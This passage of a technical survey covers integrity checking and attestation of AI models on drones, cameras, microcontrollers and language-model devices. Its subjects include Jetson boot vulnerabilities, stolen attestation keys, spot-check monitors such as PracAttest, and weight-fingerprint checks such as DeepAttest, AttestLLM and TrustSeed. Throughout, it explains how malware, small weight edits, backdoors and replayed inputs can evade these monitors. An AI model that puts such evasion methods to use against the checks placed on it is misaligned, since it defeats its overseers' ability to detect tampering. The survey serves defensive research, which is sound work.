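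These modules normally run Jetson Linux, NVIDIA's version of Linux. Whether a flaw in Jetson Linux affects a particular drone depends on which release the drone runs and whether its maker kept NVIDIA's start-up scripts or replaced them.

### Trusted code with unchecked input

On a Jetson, the signed stages load a small temporary file system called the initrd, which contains a script that finds the main disk, unlocks it and hands over to the full operating system. NVIDIA lets device makers encrypt the disk with a key that even the person installing the software never sees. At each start, the script requests the passphrase from a small program in the trusted execution environment (TEE). The program should then refuse further requests.

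The script reads which disk to open from start-up options and a settings file, and the script's signature doesn't cover either of them. If the script passes this text to the system's command interpreter without checking it, anyone who can change the text can choose what the computer runs.

On 31 March, NVIDIA (2026) published a security bulletin that covered three flaws in this part of the system.

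| Flaw | Problem | Attacker's access | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24148 | Insecure default on devices that share a machine ID | Network | 8.3, high |
| CVE-2026-24153 | Program that supplies the disk key stays enabled | Physical | 5.2, medium |
| CVE-2026-24154 | Start-up script accepts harmful options | Physical | 7.6, high |

The script flaw affected the Xavier, Orin and Thor generations of Jetson. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) classes it as command injection, in which a system treats data as instructions. Releases 35.6.4 and 36.5 fixed it on two branches of Jetson Linux. On the third branch, it affected release 38.2 but not the later 38.4. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when NVIDIA published the flaw.

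The score of 7.6 depends heavily on the need for physical access, which lowers it on the assumption that few attackers can touch the device. If an attacker could reach the flaw over a network, with the other scoring factors unchanged, it would score the maximum of 10. The higher score is probably the better guide for a drone that an enemy may shoot down and collect.

The insecure default is a different problem because one device can expose others. Linux gives each installation a machine ID that should be unique, but a manufacturer that copies one disk image to a whole production run can give every unit the same ID. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw could let an attacker read or alter encrypted data across devices that share an ID. It affected Xavier and Orin, and releases 35.6.4 and 36.5 fixed it too. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) lists severity scores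 of 8.3 from NVIDIA and 9.4 from NIST, the US standards institute. NVIDIA assumed that the attacker needs a basic account on the device, while NIST assumed that no account is needed.

### The next flaw in the same script

The March releases, 35.6.4 and 36.5.0, repaired the first flaw, but the security company ONEKEY then found another way to make the start-up script run commands on them. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* traces this second flaw to a settings file on an unencrypted part of the disk. The script ran one field from this file as part of a command.

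The attack gave ONEKEY full administrator rights early in start-up, while the program in the TEE was still answering requests for the disk key. ONEKEY could therefore obtain the key and read the encrypted disk. The attack also worked on a device already in use, with its disk encrypted. Secure boot did not stop the attack because all the code involved was NVIDIA's own trusted code.

A hash of the script would not have revealed this attack, because the attack left the script unaltered and changed its inputs, which are also part of the known good state. In a measured boot, the bootloader could record the start-up options before handing over control, and the script could record its settings file. A verifier would then see two unexpected values. This works only if the script hashes the file before doing anything else with it and someone has listed the approved settings.

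ONEKEY reported the flaw on 20 May 2026 and published it on 3 September. By then NVIDIA had released fixed versions 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1, but no fix for the 38 branch, which is used on the newest high-end modules. The fix removed the code that ran text as commands and added a format check for each field.

Kaiser advises owners who can't update immediately to protect the start-up settings menu with a password. A password isn't enough against a skilled attacker if the device still has its default key. A Jetson encrypts the relevant settings with a key derived from a value that the device maker should burn permanently into the chip. If the maker skips this step, an attacker can prepare false settings with the default key and write them directly into the memory chip, without opening the menu. The maker can prevent this only by burning in its own secret value.

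### What an update can repair

NVIDIA can replace a bad script, but Tesla cannot replace the read-only code in cars it has already sold, and the fault lies partly in the circuit that runs the code. Fully fixing those cars requires a new computer with a hardened chip. Until then, Tesla can only limit the damage, for example by having its servers reject a key it knows was stolen.

The software repair also takes more than one step. In the forum post *JetPack releases with Security Fixes*, about an earlier set of flaws, NVIDIA offers ready-made packages for developer kits and source code that customers can build into their own systems. A drone maker then has to merge the change, test the result and send it to every aircraft. Getting the update to a drone in a warehouse or a war zone may take months.

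Even after the owner installs the update, an attacker with the drone may be able to reinstall the flawed release unless the device refuses older signed releases. The update also can't make a copied disk key secret again, so if an attacker may have had access before the repair, the owner has to encrypt the disk under a new key and replace any passwords or certificates stored on it.

### What a stolen key does to attestation

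Tesla's board key works like an attestation key in other systems. Tesla's servers accept a valid signature as proof that they are communicating with a particular Autopilot computer. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) records that the group had already extracted such a key from Hardware 3. Just Auto's *German students hack into a Tesla Model 3* reports that, earlier that year, the group had also extracted from a Model 3's entertainment computer the key that identifies the car to Tesla's network.

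In a full attestation exchange, the verifier assumes that the signing key exists only inside the chip. If an attacker copies a drone's key to a laptop, the laptop can sign the verifier's nonce together with the reference values for the approved software, which are often public, and every check will pass. In the toy register chain, the drone with the altered weight would hold 95, but the laptop can sign 92. The verifier would accept this false value because the signature is valid.

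Copying a drone's key is worse than misusing it in place, because the copy keeps working after the drone has gone back to its owner with its approved software restored. Measurements cannot reveal the theft, since nothing on the drone differs from its approved state. If the key sits in a slot, an attacker who controls the drone's security processor may still be able to obtain false signatures, but only while holding that drone.

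The damage also depends on how many devices share the key. If each drone in a fleet of 500 has its own key, the operator can withdraw trust from the captured drone and keep flying the other 499. If they all share one key, the operator must either keep accepting a key the thief holds or ground the fleet until every drone has a new one. Separate keys can also help the verifier detect a theft, for instance when the same drone seems to report from two places at once.

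If the manufacturer releases models only to devices that pass attestation, a thief with a working board key could keep receiving each new version until someone revokes the key. The key is therefore more valuable than the weights on any one computer, which go out of date.

### Physical access and crash investigations

All these attacks, except those that exploit the insecure default, require physical access to the device. This is a real barrier to mass attacks, and none of the researchers showed that a stranger could remotely take over a moving Tesla or a flying drone. But owners, thieves and anyone who captures a device have that access, and an attacker who wants a model that the whole fleet uses doesn't need to open many units.

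In the conference summary of their 2023 talk, the people who broke into Tesla's computer argue that its protection keeps competitors away from Tesla's code and models, but also keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash. Kühnapfel and colleagues give privacy checks as another reason for independent access, and warn that the opportunity for such analysis is disappearing.

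A fatal crash in Florida in 2019 gives the argument some support. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a young couple beside their parked car, killing the woman and severely injuring the man. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* how the plaintiffs spent years trying to get the car's record of the moments before the collision, which Tesla said it did not have. In 2024 a hacker known as greentheonly took minutes to find the record, which had been marked for deletion, in a copy of the Autopilot computer's storage. It showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away.

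The jury found Tesla 33% liable, and the company faced $243 million in damages. Tesla asked an appeals court in November to overturn the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its own servers, and the judge did not find sufficient evidence that it had withheld the data on purpose. But the plaintiffs got the data only because they could examine the computer without relying on Tesla's search. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that this would not be possible after a similar crash today, because Tesla has tightened access.

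The dispute also showed that keeping a computer up to date can conflict with preserving evidence. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, and an expert witness for the plaintiffs explained that starting the unit triggers automatic processes, which can include software updates. These processes would normally help keep the car in its approved state, but after a crash they can overwrite data that investigators need, so it is safer to copy the storage first.

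A manufacturer could encrypt crash records with a separate key and have an independent body keep a copy of that key for investigators and courts. This would be better than leaving a flaw open for investigators, because thieves can use the flaw too. Hardware 4 already uses different keys for storage, weights and identity, so decrypting the crash records need not expose the model or let anyone impersonate the car.

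## Cameras and small sensors: spot checks, signed tokens and proofs of inference

Start-up checks miss malware that arrives later, and a traffic camera may run for months without restarting, on a network that attackers can reach. Repeating the checks while the camera runs could catch the malware, but cameras and sensors have slow processors, and the neural network already uses much of their processing time.

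### Why a full check stalls a camera

Abidi, Kumar and Sen (2021), in *Practical Attestation for Edge Devices Running Compute Heavy Machine Learning Applications*, measured how long an integrity check takes on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer that runs at 1.2 GHz. The check ran in the board's trusted execution environment (TEE). It hashed the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and compared the result with the reference value. Each check took about two seconds and paused the application while it ran. A camera system that processes five images a second would miss about ten images during each check.

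Splitting the kernel check into smaller pieces doesn't help if the order is predictable, because some malware can move around in memory. While the TEE checks the first half of the kernel, the malware sits in the second half. When the TEE pauses to let the camera work, the malware copies itself into the first half and restores the original bytes in the second, so both halves pass. Infrequent checks of the whole kernel have a similar weakness, because an intruder can break in, do the damage and clean up between two checks.

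The kernel contains the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which checks the model's weights file. An intruder who alters the kernel can make it approve any file. In Abidi and colleagues' design, the TEE therefore checks the kernel, and the kernel checks the application's files. Neither check covers the copy of the weights in working memory.

### Random pieces at random times

Their system, PracAttest, divides the 8.5 MB kernel into 2,130 segments of 4 KB. The TEE stores a reference hash for each segment, which takes 66 KB of protected memory instead of the 32 bytes that a single hash needs. A check then runs as follows:

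1. The TEE takes control of the processor and pauses the application.
2. It picks one segment at random, hashes it and compares the hash with the stored one.
3. It reads how busy the processor was just before the pause and sets a maximum waiting time in proportion.
4. It picks a random waiting time between zero and that maximum, then lets the application continue.

The waits between checks are longer when the processor is busy, so much of the checking happens while the application is idle. Even at full load, the maximum wait in the experiments was only a tenth of the time the application needed for one inference (one run of its model). Making the wait random matters as much as choosing the segment at random, because an intruder who knew when the next check was due could restore the original code just before it.

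### The odds of escaping a spot check

Suppose the software has n segments and the device checks k of them, chosen at random, in each round. A single altered segment is among the chosen ones with probability k/n, so it escapes the round with probability 1 − k/n. If every round makes a fresh choice, the probabilities multiply:

chance of escaping t rounds = (1 − k/n)ᵗ

If each round checks five of the 100 segments, it has a 95% chance of missing the altered one. The chance that 60 rounds all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

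The formula holds only if the alteration stays in place for all 60 rounds and the attacker cannot predict the random choices. Malware that removes itself after ten rounds has a 60% chance of escaping detection, and an attacker who can predict the random numbers escapes every time.

Checking segments in a fixed order works better against an alteration that never moves. Twenty rounds of five would cover all 100 segments and be certain to find it, whereas it would have a 36% chance of escaping twenty random rounds. Random checks are used despite this weakness because they can catch malware that moves.

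Large alterations are easier to find than small ones. PracAttest checks one segment at a time, so if m of its 2,130 segments contain altered code, each check misses with probability 1 − m/2,130. The main results of Abidi and colleagues assume that malware occupies about ten segments and that the TEE makes 1,608 checks:

(1 − 10/2,130)¹⁶⁰⁸ ≈ 0.0005

The malware escapes detection about once in 2,000 attempts. But if it fits into one segment, the same formula gives it a 47% chance of escaping the same 1,608 checks. Malware that small is realistic, because altering a few bytes can be enough to change what a program does.

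### Pollution, traffic and faces

PracAttest's designers built three applications to test it. The first runs on a vehicle and measures air pollution while a neural network counts nearby vehicles. The second processes five images of a road junction each second and decides every five seconds whether to switch the traffic light. In the third, a motion sensor wakes a camera when someone enters a building. One network then finds the face, and another compares it with the faces of known people.

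The table compares PracAttest with Shadow-Box, an earlier system that also tries to check the kernel while the application is idle. The last two columns show the average time each system needed for its checks, which for PracAttest were the 1,608 random checks.

| Application | Inference, no checks | Inference, PracAttest | Checking time, PracAttest | Checking time, Shadow-Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
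| Air pollution | 0.90 s | 0.95 s | 14.3 s | 701 s |
| Traffic light | 0.53 s | 0.54 s | 12.2 s | 947 s |
| Face identification | 1.36 s | 1.40 s | 15.4 s | 18.9 s |

PracAttest slowed the applications by 2% to 6%, which is less than the ordinary variation between inferences. It did much better than Shadow-Box on the two applications that run continuously, because Shadow-Box measures the processor's load only once a second and misses most of their short idle periods. The two systems performed about equally well on the face camera, which is idle most of the time.

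Small alterations take longer to detect. The pollution monitor made one check about every nine milliseconds. To find a single altered segment with 99% probability, it would need about 9,800 checks, which would take nearly a minute and a half. An intruder could lengthen this by tampering with the program that measures the processor's load, which runs in ordinary Linux. If the program always reported 100%, the waits between checks would still be random but would average 50 milliseconds, and the 9,800 checks would take more than eight minutes.

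A remote server can request the latest result from the TEE, and it treats a missing reply as a sign of compromise. This works for a camera with a reliable connection, but not for a drone whose signal is being jammed.

In PracAttest, Abidi and colleagues also assume that nobody has physical access to the device, and they exclude attacks that make approved code run in an unintended order, which leave every hash unchanged. Before deployment, they examined the applications with JOANA, which traces how information flows through a program. For the pollution monitor, they checked that the vehicle's position could not influence the pollution reading. Without this check, a developer could write software that reports cleaner air near a favoured factory, and the device would still pass attestation.

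### Two signed tokens for a microcontroller

A Raspberry Pi runs Linux and has a gigabyte of memory, but many sensors use a microcontroller, a single chip with a slow processor and a few megabytes of memory at most. In *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices*, Baciu, Braeken and colleagues (2025) designed a form of attestation for these chips. The device answers a request with two signed tokens, each a short list of claims in a format defined by the IETF.

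| | Device token | Model token |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key comes from | Chip maker | Device maker or another company |
| Main claims | Chip identity, hardware version, security state, software components | Model version, source and hash; optionally its architecture |
| Size | 547 bytes | 537 bytes without the architecture |

The tokens are separate because the chip maker usually supplies the software that writes the device token, and customers are not meant to change that software. The model token contains a nonce from the verifier and a hash of the device token. Without the hash, an intruder could combine the device token of a healthy sensor with a model token from another sensor.

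The chip signs nothing until the requester proves that it knows the model's hash. This keeps strangers from tying up the sensor with requests, as long as the hash stays secret.

The prototype ran on an STM32H573, a 250 MHz microcontroller with 2 MB of storage and 640 KB of working memory. Its models detected unusual sounds from machines. The protected firmware took up 360 KB of storage and 140 KB of working memory. The chip reserved storage for both the old and the new software so that it could install updates safely, which left about 640 KB of storage for a model. The largest model didn't fit until the researchers reduced its weights to 8 bits.

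Producing both tokens took 27.8 milliseconds, while one inference with this type of model takes 15 to 20 milliseconds on a similar chip. That delay would barely affect a sensor that attests itself once an hour. However, the chip used a model hash stored when the device was set up rather than computing a new one during the test, so the token would look the same if someone had altered the model since the last start.

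Hashing the model each time closes that gap but takes longer. Adding a description of the model's architecture as well could make attestation take up to six times as long as an inference. The description brought the sound model's token to 9,468 bytes with text labels, or 4,218 with numeric ones. For MobileNet, a common image classifier, the description would take about 55 KB. A verifier that already knows the approved hash gains little from the description. Baciu and colleagues include it mainly for networks of devices that train a model together and need to confirm that they all use the same design.

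Even a fresh hash may not match the model that actually runs. The model sits in ordinary memory, and the protected firmware receives it in 12 KB pieces through a buffer shared with the ordinary application. If the application fills that buffer, as the arrangement suggests, an intruder who controls the application could supply a clean copy of the model for hashing and run a different one.

### Sensors that nobody can reach

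Alanazi and Alshammari (2026) object in *Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments* that tokens are useful only while someone is there to receive them. They add that the two-token design does nothing once the model is running. They had in mind industrial sensors that may go months without a connection.

In their own design, the sensor makes the decision itself. It verifies the weights at start-up and before each update with ASCON, a cipher that NIST chose for small devices. The complete system, including a monitor for the model's inputs, needs 62 KB of working memory and produces a result in under 10 milliseconds. ASCON, unlike a signature, uses a secret key that both sides share. If several sensors share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one of them can approve false weights for the rest.

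This still leaves the long period between start-ups unprotected. IoTCloak (2025), by Jabbeen and two of PracAttest's designers, Kumar and Sen, addresses this problem. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it protects the memory that holds the model and its code with hardware watchpoints, a processor feature that raises an alarm when a program writes to a chosen address. The alarm goes to the protected part of the chip, where an intruder cannot suppress it. A built-in circuit computes SHA-256 hashes of data that the watchpoints can't cover.

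A watchpoint reacts as soon as a program writes to the model's memory, so an intruder has no time to alter the model and restore it before being detected. It does not detect bits flipped by a physical disturbance in the memory chip, because no program has written anything.

### Proof that the model produced the answer

Malware on a security camera could leave the approved model untouched, let the device produce an accurate attestation, and then send "no person" regardless of what the model detected. The receiver therefore needs evidence that the answer it gets is the model's output.

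A proof of execution provides this. It is a signature from protected hardware that covers both a program and the output of one particular run. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) showed how to produce one for a neural network on a microcontroller with 256 KB of working memory.

The network was too large to run inside this chip's TEE, which would have been the simplest approach. Kiri's team used a small version of the image classifier ResNet that takes up 76 KB, and the TEE had 64 KB. Running the network there would also have increased the trusted software to 34,865 lines, most of them in a neural network library, and a flaw in any of them could have exposed the signing key.

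VECODI instead runs the network in ordinary memory and uses the TEE to keep everyone else out. When someone first loads the model, the TEE checks the hashes of the code and the model against the approved ones and locks the memory that holds them. One inference then works like this:

1. The user sends a signed request with a counter that increases each time, so nobody can replay an old request.
2. The TEE checks the signature, the counter and the number of inferences that the model's owner still allows.
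3. It unlocks the memory, switches off interrupts so that no other program can run, and starts the approved code, which reads the camera and runs the network.
4. When the code has finished, the TEE erases its temporary data, locks the memory again and signs a record of the code, the model, the counter, the settings and the output.

The receiver checks the signature and compares the record with the approved code and model. If malware changes the result from "person" to "no person" in transit, the signature no longer matches. The receiver never needs to see the picture, which is an advantage for a camera in someone's home. None of the four earlier systems for Arm chips in VECODI's comparison let a receiver verify results this way.

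The limit on inferences in step 2 protects the owner's model, because an attacker who can query a network enough times can train a copy from its outputs without seeing the weights.

### What the proof costs

The trusted code shrank to 1,523 lines, and it stays the same whichever network or camera the device uses. The running times on the 110 MHz test board were:

| Step | Time | When the device needs it |
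|---|---|---|
| Register a user's permission | 457 ms | When the permission changes |
| Load and check the model | 77 ms | Once per session |
| Run the network | 1,162 ms | For every image |
| Sign the proof | 230 ms | For every proof |

Kiri and colleagues report an overhead of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. They exclude the time taken to sign the result because, they argue, any device would have to sign its results for a receiver to trust them. With the signature included, each result takes about 20% longer than it would on a camera that signs nothing. They suggest processing several images in one run and signing the results together. With ten images, the signature would add about 23 milliseconds per image, but the first result could not be signed until the last was ready.

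In a trial with a real camera, ten inferences took an average of 1.43 seconds each, almost exactly as long as without the protection. The researchers also attacked their own board, trying once each to read the hidden part of the model, overwrite the code, replay a request, exceed the allowance and substitute another model. The chip blocked every attempt. One try of each kind shows that the defences work as designed, but it is little evidence of how well they would resist a determined attacker.

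Under VECODI, the chip can't respond to anything else while the network runs, which takes more than a second. That is acceptable for a camera that counts visitors, but a drone's flight controller has to correct the motors many times a second, so it would need its own processor. VECODI would also need an extension to support cameras that deliver images through interrupts.

The proof also depends on the approved code being free of serious bugs. If an attacker could use a specially prepared image to take over the code that reads the camera, they could choose the output, and the TEE would still sign it. The signing key would remain safe because the network runs outside the TEE. The threat model excludes physical attacks such as voltage glitches, which defeated Tesla's driving computer, but Kiri and colleagues cite research that used glitches against the protections on this class of chip.

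### A whole model in a protected virtual machine

In 2024 a group at Imperial College London tested Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), which runs on larger processors. CCA lets a running device create protected virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems), called realms. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. With CCA, it can start and stop a realm but cannot read its contents. A realm can use as much memory as the device has to spare, while Arm's older TEE typically offers 16 to 64 MB.

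*GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could use a realm to deliver a model to a customer's device. The device starts a realm from a published image, and trusted firmware measures its contents. Once the realm has attested itself and the hardware to the company, the company sends the model over an encrypted connection. The model never leaves the realm unencrypted.

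The experiment covered only part of this plan. No board with CCA was available, so the researchers used Arm's simulator on a desktop computer and ran a 16 MB image classifier inside a simulated realm. They could not test attestation because the simulator lacked the security module that signs evidence about the hardware.

The simulator counts instructions correctly but does not reproduce the speed of a real chip, so how long these operations would take on a real device is still unknown. One inference took 362 million instructions in the realm, about 1.6 times the 222 million it took in an ordinary virtual machine. Most of the increase came from the extra steps needed each time control passes between the hypervisor and the realm. Starting the realm took 27 times as many instructions as starting an ordinary virtual machine, so a device would do better to keep one realm running than to create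 a new one for each image.

GuaranTEE's attestation would show that the right model is in the right place but, unlike VECODI's proof, would not cover individual answers. The prototype passes images and results through a folder that ordinary programs can also use, so malware outside the realm could swap the image before the model reads it or rewrite the answer afterwards. Siby and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest connecting sensors directly to the realm. Signing each output inside the realm would make rewritten answers detectable. The hypervisor can also keep the realm from running, in which case the device gives no answers.

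### A correct model and a false picture

A proof of execution ties an answer to a model and to the code that read the sensor, but it doesn't show that the input was a live view of the scene. In the VECODI trial, the images reached the chip over a serial cable, and the proof showed only that the approved code had processed whatever arrived on it. Someone could unplug the camera, connect a laptop and replay yesterday's footage of an empty street. The model would correctly find no person in the footage, and the TEE would sign the result with the current counter value.

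Signing every frame would prevent this substitution, but it would add another key to protect and more work for a slow chip. A signature would not help if someone put a printed photograph in front of the camera's lens or covered the pollution monitor's air intake with a filter. These attacks require no knowledge of computers and leave the device in its known good state.

Checking whether inputs are plausible can catch some manipulation. Alanazi and Alshammari's monitor compares the statistical pattern of recent inputs with the normal pattern and strengthens the sensor's defences when the two diverge. In their tests, attacks with manipulated inputs succeeded 38.9% of the time against the complete system, compared with 60% to 84% against unprotected models. The tests used network data from industrial devices, and the design assumes that the connection between the sensor and the processor is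 trustworthy.

A second, independent sensor is harder to fool than a statistical monitor. If a motion detector fires while the camera reports an empty corridor, someone should check the corridor. A statistical monitor would probably miss a replayed recording of an ordinary empty corridor, because the recording has the same pattern as live footage.

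## Checking a model by its fingerprint or its answers: DeepAttest, AttestLLM and TrustSeed

Larger models take longer to hash. The Raspberry Pi that Abidi and colleagues tested took about two seconds to hash 8.5 MB, which is about the size of the image classifier MobileNet (8.4 MB). At that speed, hashing an 8 GB language model would take more than half an hour. Three research designs therefore check a model without hashing all of it. DeepAttest and AttestLLM look for a hidden mark in some of the weights, while TrustSeed checks how the model responds to an input. On a large model, these checks are faster than a full hash, but they can miss changes that a hash would reveal.

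### Memory limits and copying time

A TEE usually has little memory. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 to 32 MB for TrustZone, Arm's older TEE. Intel's SGX offered 128 MB in 2019, less than the 189 MB of ResNet-101, a common vision network of the time.

These limits make it hard to run a large model inside a TEE, but the TEE can still hash one, because a hash function reads a file in small pieces and keeps only a short intermediate value. The main drawback is the time this takes, since every byte has to pass through the TEE.

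The memory limit has also become less strict. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs an 8 GB version of the language model Llama 3 inside TrustZone on a small Arm board. The system lends ordinary memory to the TEE while the model runs and takes it back afterwards. A simple version delayed the first word of an answer by 11.6 seconds, mostly because it had to free memory and read the weights from storage. TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by loading later layers while it computes the first ones. It also lets the TEE use the board's neural accelerator. Across the models tested, text generation was on average 1.3% to 4.9% slower than outside the TEE. A device that already reads all its weights at loading time could hash them in the same pass.

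### DeepAttest: a fingerprint in the weights

Chen, Fu and colleagues designed *DeepAttest* (2019) to protect the intellectual property of companies that sell AI hardware, by making a device run only models bought from its maker. Safety was not their aim, but their list of threats included an attacker who alters part of an approved model.

The maker gives each device its own code, 31 bits long in the experiments, and uses secret vectors to turn it into a fingerprint, *f*. It then chooses layers that hold about a tenth of the network's weights, averages the weights in each layer across the layer's outputs, and multiplies these averages, *w*, by a secret matrix, *X*. Five more passes through the training data bring the product close to the fingerprint. During this training, the network minimises

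total error = ordinary error + 0.1 × mean squared difference between *f* and *Xw*

This works because a large network can reach almost the same accuracy with many different sets of weights, so training can find a set that also carries the fingerprint. Adding the fingerprint changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all four networks tested.

To check a model, the TEE copies in the marked layers, repeats the multiplication and converts the result back into bits. It blocks the model if any bit is wrong. In a toy version with four weights and three bits, the secret matrix determines which weights the TEE adds and which it subtracts. A positive sum gives 1 and a negative sum gives 0.

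| Weights | Sum 1 (+ − + −) | Sum 2 (+ + − −) | Sum 3 (+ − − +) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 0.42, −0.10, 0.35, 0.27 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.44 | 101 |
| Fourth weight cut to 0.07 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.24 | 101 |
| Second weight raised to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 111 |

A hash would reject both the second and third models, but this check rejects only the third. The second passes even though one of its weights has shrunk by about three quarters.

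The device checks the model when the program starts, when the operating system reports a change in the model's memory, and when a trusted timer sends a signal. The network pauses until the check is over. The device also stores the weights in a shuffled order so an attacker cannot tell which ones carry the fingerprint.

With one check per 100 images, DeepAttest added an average of 7.2% to running time and 4.1% to energy use on a desktop processor with SGX. On a simulated graphics processor with its own TEE, the figures were 4.4% and 1.2%. Running the whole network inside SGX made it about 12 times slower.

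### AttestLLM: random layers of a language model

One of DeepAttest's designers, Farinaz Koushanfar, also worked on AttestLLM, which applies the idea to models with billions of weights. The purpose is again commercial, such as stopping a reseller from replacing the language model that the device maker installed.

AttestLLM puts a watermark in each layer's output. Before release, the maker runs 64 sample texts through the model and records the values that enter each layer. It then adjusts the layer's weights until the layer's output, multiplied by a secret matrix, gives the watermark's bits. Each layer carries 20 bits on average. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits disturbs the watermark, so the maker adjusts them again. Without this second adjustment, one layer in eight of a small 4-bit model failed the check.

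Because the device stores the recorded inputs in encrypted form, the TEE can test any layer without running the ones before it:

1. After every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generates, a trusted timer calls for a check.
2. The TEE chooses between two and six layers at random, depending on the model, and the device copies them into a protected virtual machine with 512 MB of memory.
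3. The TEE feeds each layer the recorded inputs for 16 of the samples and reads the bits.
4. If any bit is wrong, the TEE stops the model and resets the device.

If an attacker has altered *t* of the model's *M* layers and each round tests *k*, the chance that one round tests none of the altered layers is

(ways to choose *k* layers from the *M* − *t* unaltered ones) ÷ (ways to choose *k* from all *M*)

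As with the spot checks on cameras, this chance is multiplied by itself for every further round. Zhang and colleagues work through the case of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Each round tests four layers, and the attacker has altered four:

35,960 ÷ 58,905 ≈ 0.61 for one round

0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.007 for ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens

An attacker who alters a single layer is much more likely to escape detection, with a chance of 32/36 in one round and about 31% over ten rounds.

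Zhang and colleagues assume four altered layers because AttestLLM, like DeepAttest, shuffles the weights in memory. An attacker who wants to replace the whole model would have to find every piece of it, and they expect such an attacker to replace only about a tenth of the layers. Shuffling gives less protection against an attacker who needs to find only one layer.

AttestLLM was tested on six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion weights, in 4-bit and 8-bit versions. The device had an eight-core Arm processor and 16 GB of memory, and ran Android 13. The checks added an average of 9.3% to the time per token for the 4-bit models and 8.3% for the 8-bit ones, and about 7% to the energy use of both. Running the models piece by piece inside the TEE added 473% and 626% to the time per token. That comparison overstates AttestLLM's advantage, because Wang and colleagues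 later kept a whole model in the TEE and lost less than 5% of generation speed. Their system took an average of 5% to 28% longer to produce the first word, and they used different software, so their results are only roughly comparable with AttestLLM's.

### TrustSeed: a question with no stored answer

Testing a network by its answers is an older idea. *VerIDeep* (2018) describes how to find test images whose results change sharply when someone alters the weights. On a face-recognition network with a planted backdoor, two such images revealed the tampering 99.8% of the time. Because the images stay the same, an attacker who learns which ones the verifier uses can store the correct answers and send them back.

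Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *TrustSeed*, solve this by changing the model for each test:

1. The verifier sends the device's TEE a random token and a secret random seed over an encrypted connection.
2. The TEE uses the seed to choose a set of weights and changes each by a certain amount. The verifier makes the same changes to its own approved copy.
3. Both run the changed model once on the token.
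4. The TEE hashes two signals together, the output of the last hidden layer and the model's final probabilities, and signs the hash. The verifier compares it with its own.
5. The TEE reverses its changes, and the model returns to work.

The changes are relative to the current weights, so a change that falls on a weight the attacker altered doesn't erase the alteration. An attacker with a perfect copy of the approved model still can't prepare the answer in advance, because it depends on a seed the verifier has not yet sent. Changing 700 weights flipped at least 30% of the bits in the model's output. An ideal scheme would flip half, but the attacker would still have to guess every bit correctly, and even small language models have at least 512 values in the last hidden layer.

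Alsharkawy and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on language models:

| Attack | Model | Alteration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen bit flips | RoBERTa | 3 bits | Accuracy fell from 94% to 50% |
| Chosen bit flips | GPT-2 Medium | 1 bit | Output became useless |
| Poisoned training data | RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium | Retraining on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned | Backdoor always worked |
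| Direct weight poisoning | GPT-2 XL | 2% of the weights | Backdoor always worked |

TrustSeed detected all of them. On two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, it was also faster than hashing the whole model. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a full hash took 11.6 times as long for RoBERTa and 30 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On the smaller Orin Nano, it took 11 times as long for RoBERTa and 7 times as long for GPT-2 Medium. The 127-fold advantage that the researchers highlight comes from a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

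### Small alterations

Watermarks began as a way to prove ownership, so designers made them to survive changes to the model. *EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024), for instance, places a watermark in the weights that matter most to a language model, so that a thief who overwrites enough of them to remove it also ruins the model. Integrity checks need marks that break when someone alters the model. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) reviews marks designed to do this and reports that some of them still miss changes.

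DeepAttest and AttestLLM fall between the two types. They reject a model if a single bit of the mark is wrong, but a bit changes only if the model is altered enough, as in the toy example.

Chen and colleagues tested DeepAttest by adding random noise to the marked layers, and even small amounts of noise broke the fingerprint. They did not add noise to the other nine tenths of the weights, where it couldn't affect the fingerprint at all. For tampering there, DeepAttest relies on the operating system to notice the change, and Alsharkawy and colleagues object that small devices often lack such monitoring. Shuffling helps only against large alterations. If a tenth of the memory blocks carry the mark, the chance that a run of *s* altered blocks misses all of them is

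e^(−0.1 × *s*)

This comes to 90% for one block and 37% for ten. The paper's 10% limit on an attacker's chance of success applies only when the attacker alters more than 4% of the memory, or about 11 MB for the image classifier VGG16.

In AttestLLM's smallest test, Zhang and colleagues retrained four of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, and all four failed. When they retrained the whole model, every layer failed, but about 85% of the watermark bits were still correct, which is an average of only about three wrong bits out of 20 per layer. A much smaller edit, which they did not test, could plausibly leave all 20 intact. The evasion formula would then no longer apply, because it assumes that an altered layer always fails when tested, and the edit could go undetected through any number of rounds.

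TrustSeed is the only one of the three with published results for single-bit changes. Its designers flipped the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights, running 1,000 trials for each setting. The check detected tampering in about 70% of trials with one flip and in every trial with seven. This is consistent with the check having an independent 30% chance of missing each flip, in which case it would miss all seven in only about 2 of 10,000 trials. The bit-flip attacks in the table were easier to detect because they targeted the most damaging bits.

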